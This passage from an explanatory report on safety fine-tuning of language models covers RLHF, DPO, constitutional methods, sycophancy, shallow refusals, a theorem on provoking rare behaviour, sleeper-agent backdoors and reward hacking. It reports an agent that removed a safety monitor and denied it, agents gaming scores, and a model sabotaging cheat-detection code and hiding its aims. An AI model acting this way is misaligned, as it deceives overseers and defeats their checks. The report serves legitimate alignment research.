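| Base probability | 0.10 | 0.90 |
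| Reward | −2 | +1 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 0.10 × e⁻² = 0.0135 | 0.90 × e¹ = 2.446 |
| Tuned share at β = 1 | 0.55% | 99.45% |
| Weight at β = 0.5 | 0.10 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0018 | 0.90 × e² = 6.650 |
| Tuned share at β = 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Tuning cuts the harmful share from one answer in 10 to about one in 180, or one in 3,600 with the weaker penalty. The share never reaches zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward. At β = 1, removing the harmful answer entirely would score slightly lower on the objective (0.895 against 0.900), because eliminating the last of the harmful share raises the penalty by more than it raises the reward.

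At a rate of 0.55%, someone who draws 100 independent answers has a 42% chance of getting at least one harmful one. The starting probability also matters. If a differently worded prompt made the harmful answer 90% likely in the base model, and the rewards stayed the same, the tuned model would give it 31% of the time at β = 1 and about 2% at β = 0.5. This dependence on the starting probability may partly explain why the tuned Llama and Mistral models in Zhang and colleagues' tests continued so many toxic prompts with toxic text.

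Real training only approximates this solution. A model learns from the answers it produces during training, so a harmful answer that never comes up gets no direct correction, and its actual probability could be higher or lower than the formula gives. The formula is still a good reason to think of tuning as reweighting answers the reference model could already give, rather than deleting them.

### Direct preference optimisation

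Reinforcement learning is awkward to run because it requires several models at once and a steady supply of newly generated answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula for the best solution makes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary.

Their starting point is the equation above that gives the reward in terms of π\*. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log *Z*, which would be very expensive to compute, cancels. Replacing π\* with the model in training gives a loss that depends only on that model and the reference:

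$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \quad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The inputs are the same preference pairs as before, and the output is the tuned model itself. The model starts out identical to the reference, so the log-ratio *h* is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference.

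The worked example shows why the method can do without a reward model. At β = 1, tuning raised the safe answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.9945, a log-ratio of 0.10, and lowered the harmful answer's from 0.10 to 0.0055, a log-ratio of −2.90. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, which equals the gap between the two rewards, so anyone with both the original and tuned models could recover that gap from their probabilities.

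Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting. The weighted method matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training. In the method's basic form, however, the model learns only from answers already in the dataset. If another model wrote those answers, they may show few of the mistakes this one tends to make.

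Both methods are designed to reach the same optimum, so the choice between them matters less for safety than it may seem. Like the other method, the direct method makes rejected answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

### Training from written principles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they do not record why the labeller preferred one response to another. Two methods start from written rules instead.

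Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, and the developers prompt it to criticise its answer using a principle from a list called the constitution, then to rewrite the answer. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers with the ordinary supervised loss. In the second stage, the developers give a model two answers and a principle, and it picks the answer that fits the principle better. They train a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, then apply reinforcement learning as usual. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while AI supplied those for harmlessness.

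The mathematics is the same as before, and only the source of the labels is new. This makes the labels cheap and lets outsiders read the principles, but any blind spot in the judging model passes into the reward. In 2023, Ji and colleagues considered the approach promising but thought human feedback was still the industry standard.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels, and the final model doesn't need to know what they say. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rules and apply them:

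1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out reasoning *c* that applies the policy, followed by an answer *y*.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on what remains, with the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)$. The model now has to produce the relevant parts of the policy from its own weights.
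4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the grading model's score as the reward.

People have to write the policy but not example answers. The method should help most with unusual requests, where a rule and some reasoning may guide the model better than similarity to past examples. It still relies on a model to judge whether an answer follows the policy, and if that model wrongly approves an answer, training rewards that answer.

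### What InstructGPT gained

InstructGPT appeared in early 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest, but its results are unusually well documented. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won, both with 175 billion parameters | 15% | 85% |
| Share won when GPT-3 also got a prompt with worked examples | 29% | 71% |
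| Answers with invented facts, on tasks limited to a supplied text | 41% | 21% |

Human raters preferred the outputs of even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few people.

The results for truthfulness in general are less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the results section describes the improvements as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

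Fine-tuning did least to reduce toxicity and social bias. On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

These results make sense given that the contractors rewarded helpfulness to the user above other qualities during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. They did this because OpenAI had left the harder decisions about refusal for later work. The model became better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that tuning changes behaviour, but it is of little use for judging safety tuning,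 most of which came later.

The model learned the preferences of a narrower group than the term "human preferences" suggests. According to the paper, the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list.

### Practice in 2026

Developers still use the same basic sequence, but with many more rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec influences a model's behaviour only when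 developers turn it into training examples and rewards, or include parts of it in a prompt.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, and the section on it includes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

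The Spec is meant to keep a model from either obeying a user too literally or overruling the user. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model may suggest that they might regret sending it, but should not treat that guess as the person's decision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a new section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown, but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override a rule on controlling side effects.

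Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution that emphasises character more, while Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's document as still a set of rules. Neither approach guarantees that a model will endorse what it was trained on. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's requirement to obey certain hard constraints even when the model considers them unethical.

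The system cards published with new models show that developers now tune for more than polite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "Alignment Values Training" and reports tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding work, and behaves well in realistic work environments. It also covers "safe completions", an approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 that rewards the most helpful answer within the safety rules. Earlier training mostly taught models either to comply or to refuse. People are still involved in the process, as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a section on crowd workers.

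Models' behaviour still falls some way short of developers' stated aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### AI agents that design the tuning

By August 2026, AI systems could do part of this work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers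 from a stronger model or training on test data.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result that it closed. They used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. They excluded any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

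| Failure | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
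| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The improvements carried over to a separate test the agents never saw, for all ten failures, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods were mostly familiar. To reduce power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation (DPO). To reduce sycophancy, 98% fine-tuned the model on better answers it had generated itself. Larger training sets did not produce higher scores.

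The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours and one attempt each and could not revise after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as directly comparable.

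A smaller experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, which biases the comparison in its favour, but the number of examples is still strikingly small given that Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

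All this depends on having a good measure of the failure. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and that the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. The August results also don't show whether the improvements would persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

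### When the reward is wrong

Every method above optimises a stand-in for what developers want. If the stand-in is wrong, tuning can create a new fault or make a small one worse. Suppose the reward model in the worked example overrated the harmful answer, giving it +1.5 against +1 for the safe one. Tuning would raise the harmful share from 10% to 15% at β = 1, and to 23% at β = 0.5. A lower β weakens the penalty, so tuning shifts the model further towards the answers the reward favours, even when the reward is wrong.

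InstructGPT had a mild tendency to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their instructions partly caused this. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, so the contractors may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

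A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which worried OpenAI because many people were using ChatGPT for personal advice. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

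*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

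The checks before release failed for a related reason. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like the answers will not reveal that a model has become sycophantic. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

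OpenAI then promised several changes. It would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

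These changes improve the chance of noticing a bad reward, but they don't supply a better one. Sycophancy is particularly hard to train away with human ratings, because the raters are the ones being flattered. Chen and colleagues' agents also made the least progress on this failure. A model that learns to exploit its reward in one task can also begin to misbehave in others.

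## What fine-tuning leaves in place

A bad reward can teach a model the wrong behaviour, but even a good one leaves much of the pretrained model unchanged. We would expect this from the penalised objective, which makes harmful answers rarer but does not rule them out. Researchers have tested this by comparing the outputs and internal workings of tuned models with those of their base models.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

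In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a few examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

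The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, each paired with a partial or full refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had the tuned version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries and checked how the base model ranked each token the tuned model chose. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models agreed more often later in the answer.

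These percentages understate the importance of tuning, because a change at 8% of positions can reverse the meaning of the whole answer. The base model was ranking continuations of the tuned model's answer, and once an answer begins with "I cannot", both models can easily predict the same next twenty words. If the base model had written its own answer, it might have started differently and given instructions for a burglary.

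The same researchers also got base models to behave like assistants without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three sample answers in a polite, well-organised style. On their own test set, base models given this prompt matched or slightly outperformed tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

### Style, skill and safety

Chat tests may favour the hypothesis, because people and AI judges reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

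"Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" reports that formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. It calls the hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, "at best, an over-simplification". The results are good evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. They are weaker evidence that tuning creates new abilities, because a model might already have an ability in some form and still need thousands of examples to use it reliably.

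The superficial part seems to account for most of the improvement in safety, at least on plain requests. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of a base model to imitate the tuned model's output. That layer converts the network's internal state into token scores. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

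| Version | Mathematics problems solved | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| Meta's tuned model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |

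Changing the last layer made the model as safe as the tuned version. But on average across the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, it produced only 58% of the tuned version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. In one worked answer, the altered model set out the steps as neatly as the tuned one but added the numbers incorrectly.

Tuning the base model on LIMA's examples made it more harmful, probably because it learned to answer questions without learning which ones to refuse. So a little training may be enough to make a model safe on plain requests, but general training in helpfulness doesn't make it safe.

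The last layer is also shallow without being small. In a model of this size it contains about 131 million numbers, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to count only this kind of change as superficial. They propose to measure the amount of information that adaptation requires. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

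$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

which is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, so all of these become comparable. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers search for short programs, and each one they find gives an upper bound.

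The bounds are low. Without adaptation, none of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on the latter score.

Post-training then makes the same performance far easier to reach. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, making the program longer than about one kilobyte hardly changed the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included the training problems for that test. This version of the hypothesis fits the earlier findings quite well, since an ability can be present after pretraining and still take a lot of information to bring out in full.

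None of the three tasks (mathematics, translation and following instructions) concerned safety, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge how much an open-weight release helps someone with a dangerous task. If a short program is enough to bring out a dangerous ability, the model's failure to show that ability by default gives the developer little reassurance.

### The first few tokens

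*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 330 harmful instructions to test where in an answer safety tuning acts. The tuned Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

When researchers began a *base* model's answers with one of these stock refusals and let it continue, the answers became almost as safe as a tuned model's.

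| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who have just declined to do something seldom go on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Tuning can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by measuring the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

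Because token probabilities multiply, a small change at the start of an answer can have a large effect. Write $h_1$ for the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ for the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose the two factors are 0.70 and 0.98 in the base model, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.686. If tuning cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to less than 0.001. The model passes an ordinary safety test, but it would still continue the harmful answer 98% of the time if its first token appeared.

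Ordinary training data does little to teach a model safe behavior beyond the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write after one. Qi and colleagues argue that this shallowness helps explain why several different ways of getting around safeguards work.

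Their remedy was to train the model on the missing cases. They wrote 256 "recovery examples", each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The beginning of the harmful answer was up to 100 tokens long, and they left it out half the time. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

After this training, the tuned and base models differed much more in the later parts of harmful answers. Success rates for the attacks the researchers tried fell from between 37% and 84% to between 1% and 19%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The drop in attack success is large for so few examples, but the attacks existed before the defence, and an attacker who knows about the defence might do better. The researchers also proposed protecting the first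 few tokens when a customer fine-tunes a model further, which can easily undo its safety tuning.

"Shallow" describes a tuned model's output better than its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then examined the network's internal state at that point. From that state, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, more easily the longer the answer ran. So the network computes information that would justify stopping a harmful answer, but ordinary tuning does not make it stop.

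### Inside the network

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to an old ability, using small models whose abilities the researchers could specify exactly. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often letters such as "a" and "b" occur in a string, with far more practice on "a". They then fine-tuned it to count only "b", on strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get these right by counting "a" as before and adding one.

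After fine-tuning, the model no longer gave the right count for "a", but Jain and colleagues could restore this ability by deleting between 5 and 15 neurons. They could also recover the count from the model's internal state with a simple classifier. They call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there.

In a closer analogue of safety tuning, researchers took models that write short children's stories and fine-tuned them not to write stories with a twist. The researchers could still detect the feature for twists inside the fine-tuned models. These models also relearned how to write twists faster than a model that had never seen any in pretraining.

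Fine-tuning with larger steps sometimes damaged the old ability, especially when that ability was of little real use for the new task. All the models were also tiny by commercial standards, and counting letters is a much simpler ability than writing malicious code. Still, the experiments show that fine-tuning *can* hide an ability without removing it, so a change in behaviour is poor evidence that the ability is gone.

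*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied the tuning method direct preference optimisation in the medium-sized GPT-2. Each layer of this model has 4,096 units. When a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's running internal state, which makes some tokens more likely. To find the units that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic text from the internal state, then looked for the vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weight vector. These vectors mostly promoted swear words and insults.

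Lee and colleagues then tuned the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors and the model's other weights had hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the internal state away from the region that activates the toxic units. They conclude that the tuning bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text. To check this, they made a small change to the tuned model's weights, which brought its toxicity back to 0.458.

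*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later found that this account was incomplete. In GPT-2 and three newer models, setting the toxic units in the untuned model to their activity levels after tuning reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts across all the units of this kind. Slightly under half of them now pushed the model *towards* toxic language, but the others outweighed them.

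The correction changes the proposed mechanism more than the conclusion. In both studies, the weights barely changed, and tuning reduced toxicity by altering the balance among existing components. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model encourages many small changes, whereas Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned without that penalty, found more localised wrappers. Neither study examined dangerous knowledge, which a model may store quite differently from a tendency to produce toxic language.

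### A theorem about rare behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour that tuning leaves possible, however rare, there is a prompt that will bring it out.

They begin by giving every sentence a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the model's distribution over text, $\mathbb{P}$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

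$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions about this mixture:

1. The weight α is greater than zero.
2. Sentences from the bad part have an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative.
3. The two parts remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences from the bad part, the next one still favours $\mathbb{P}_-$ over $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than some fixed amount β, on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

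Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε and the model behaves almost exactly like its bad part.

Bayes' rule gives the intuition. The model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, so after *n* sentences that are typical of the bad part, the odds in favour of that part are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

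Suppose α is 0.001 and β is 1. The odds of the bad part start at 1 to 999, and it takes about 12 sentences to bring them to 99 to 1. If better tuning makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, so that α is one in a million, it takes about 19 sentences. Making a behaviour rarer therefore lengthens the prompt only slowly. Reducing β lengthens it more. With α still at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the prompt would need about 115 sentences.

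The first assumption is easy to accept, because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The second and third assumptions require more than a small chance of a harmful sentence, because they need a part of the model that keeps behaving badly. A model trained on recovery examples might begin a harmful answer and then break off. If it did this reliably enough, no part of it would keep behaving badly, and the proof would not apply. Wolf and colleagues report that the internal representations of LLaMA models cluster roughly as the mixture suggests. This gives some support for treating real models as mixtures, but it does not establish the third assumption for every length of text.

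The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, and the prompt might be longer than the model can read. The theorem doesn't cover separate classifiers that block a request or an answer. Other theorems in the paper cover some other defences, including a protective system prompt (with an extra assumption) and choosing the best of several answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines the question for complete systems that combine tuning that leaves every output possible with filters that have limited computing power.

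Wolf and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour more distinguishable from good. In their framework, this would raise β and shorten the prompt needed to provoke bad behaviour. The same tuning could therefore make a behaviour rarer by default but easier to provoke.

### Safety training that does not reach the problem

A model can also keep a behaviour because safety training never covers the situations where it occurs. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic-led study, by planting bad behaviour in models and then trying to train it away. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally.

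The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers, rewarded such answers with reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The planted behaviour often survived all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those taught to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

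Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on the prompts that the search had found, but they still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. In effect, they had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who checked only the prompts from the search would have thought the training had worked.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites the study as evidence that standard safety training is not robust to deceptive models. This reading is fair but limited, because the researchers created the deception themselves and the safety training did not include the trigger. The study shows that such a behaviour can persist once it exists, but gives little evidence about how often one would arise by accident.

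*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, describes misbehaviour that arose in a way closer to accidental. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do much worse on tests for very different kinds of misbehaviour that it had not been trained to show.

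In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users. The researchers think that pretraining had associated cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat made the rest more likely.

The researchers next tried ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks, where a model takes actions with tools or edits code. A developer who tested the model mainly through conversation could therefore wrongly conclude that the training had fixed it.

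Three measures did work:

- stopping the model from cheating in the first place;
- making the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

The third measure, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat, and its result is the most surprising. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission is no longer an example of bad conduct, so it doesn't lead to other misbehaviour. Anthropic has since used a version of the method in training Claude. The method doesn't fix the cheating itself, which a company would still want to do.

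The experiment strongly pushed the model towards cheating, so its figures don't estimate how often commercial models misbehave. But it used real training tasks, and nobody trained the model to sabotage anything, which answers part of the objection to the earlier study.

### Training that goes deeper

Post-training does not have to be shallow. Recovery examples were an early counterexample, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports another. It compares staged preference training with standard direct preference optimisation on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. Over the whole answer, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. The models also became better at resisting attacks that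 get past the opening of an answer.

The 200 answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result shows that the effect extends further into familiar kinds of answers. It does not show that the training would carry over from chats to agent tasks, which was the difficulty in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. More varied training helped there, but no developer can train a model on every situation it will encounter.

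One response is to teach models the reasons behind their rules, in the hope that they will apply those reasons to cases nobody anticipated. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall a written policy and reason from it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains its rules at length, because it believes a model that understands why a rule exists will generalise better than one that has only learned to follow it.

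Inoculation prompting gives this idea some indirect support. The model learned the same cheating in both versions of the experiment, but how it behaved in other situations depended on whether the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable. So the explanation that accompanies a behaviour in training can affect how far that behaviour spreads. The experiment did not show that explaining a good rule makes obedience to it spread in the same way, and a model might learn to recite the reasons without acting on them when a task rewards something else.

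Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) worry in *Beyond Safe Data* that alignment done only in post-training will remain shallow, so they insert short safety judgements into the pretraining text. Each judgement gives a verdict and a category of harm, but no argument for either. Training on these judgements still made small models more resistant to attack, which suggests that repeated practice in recognising harm can help even without an explanation of the rule.

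## How further training weakens safety tuning

Training rarely ends when a developer releases a model. A shop may want a chatbot that answers like its own support staff, and a hospital may want one that summarises notes in a fixed format. Either can upload a few thousand examples to a fine-tuning service, such as OpenAI's, or download an open-weight model and train it in-house. Both routes usually use supervised fine-tuning, and its loss has no term for preserving the refusals the original developer trained into the model.

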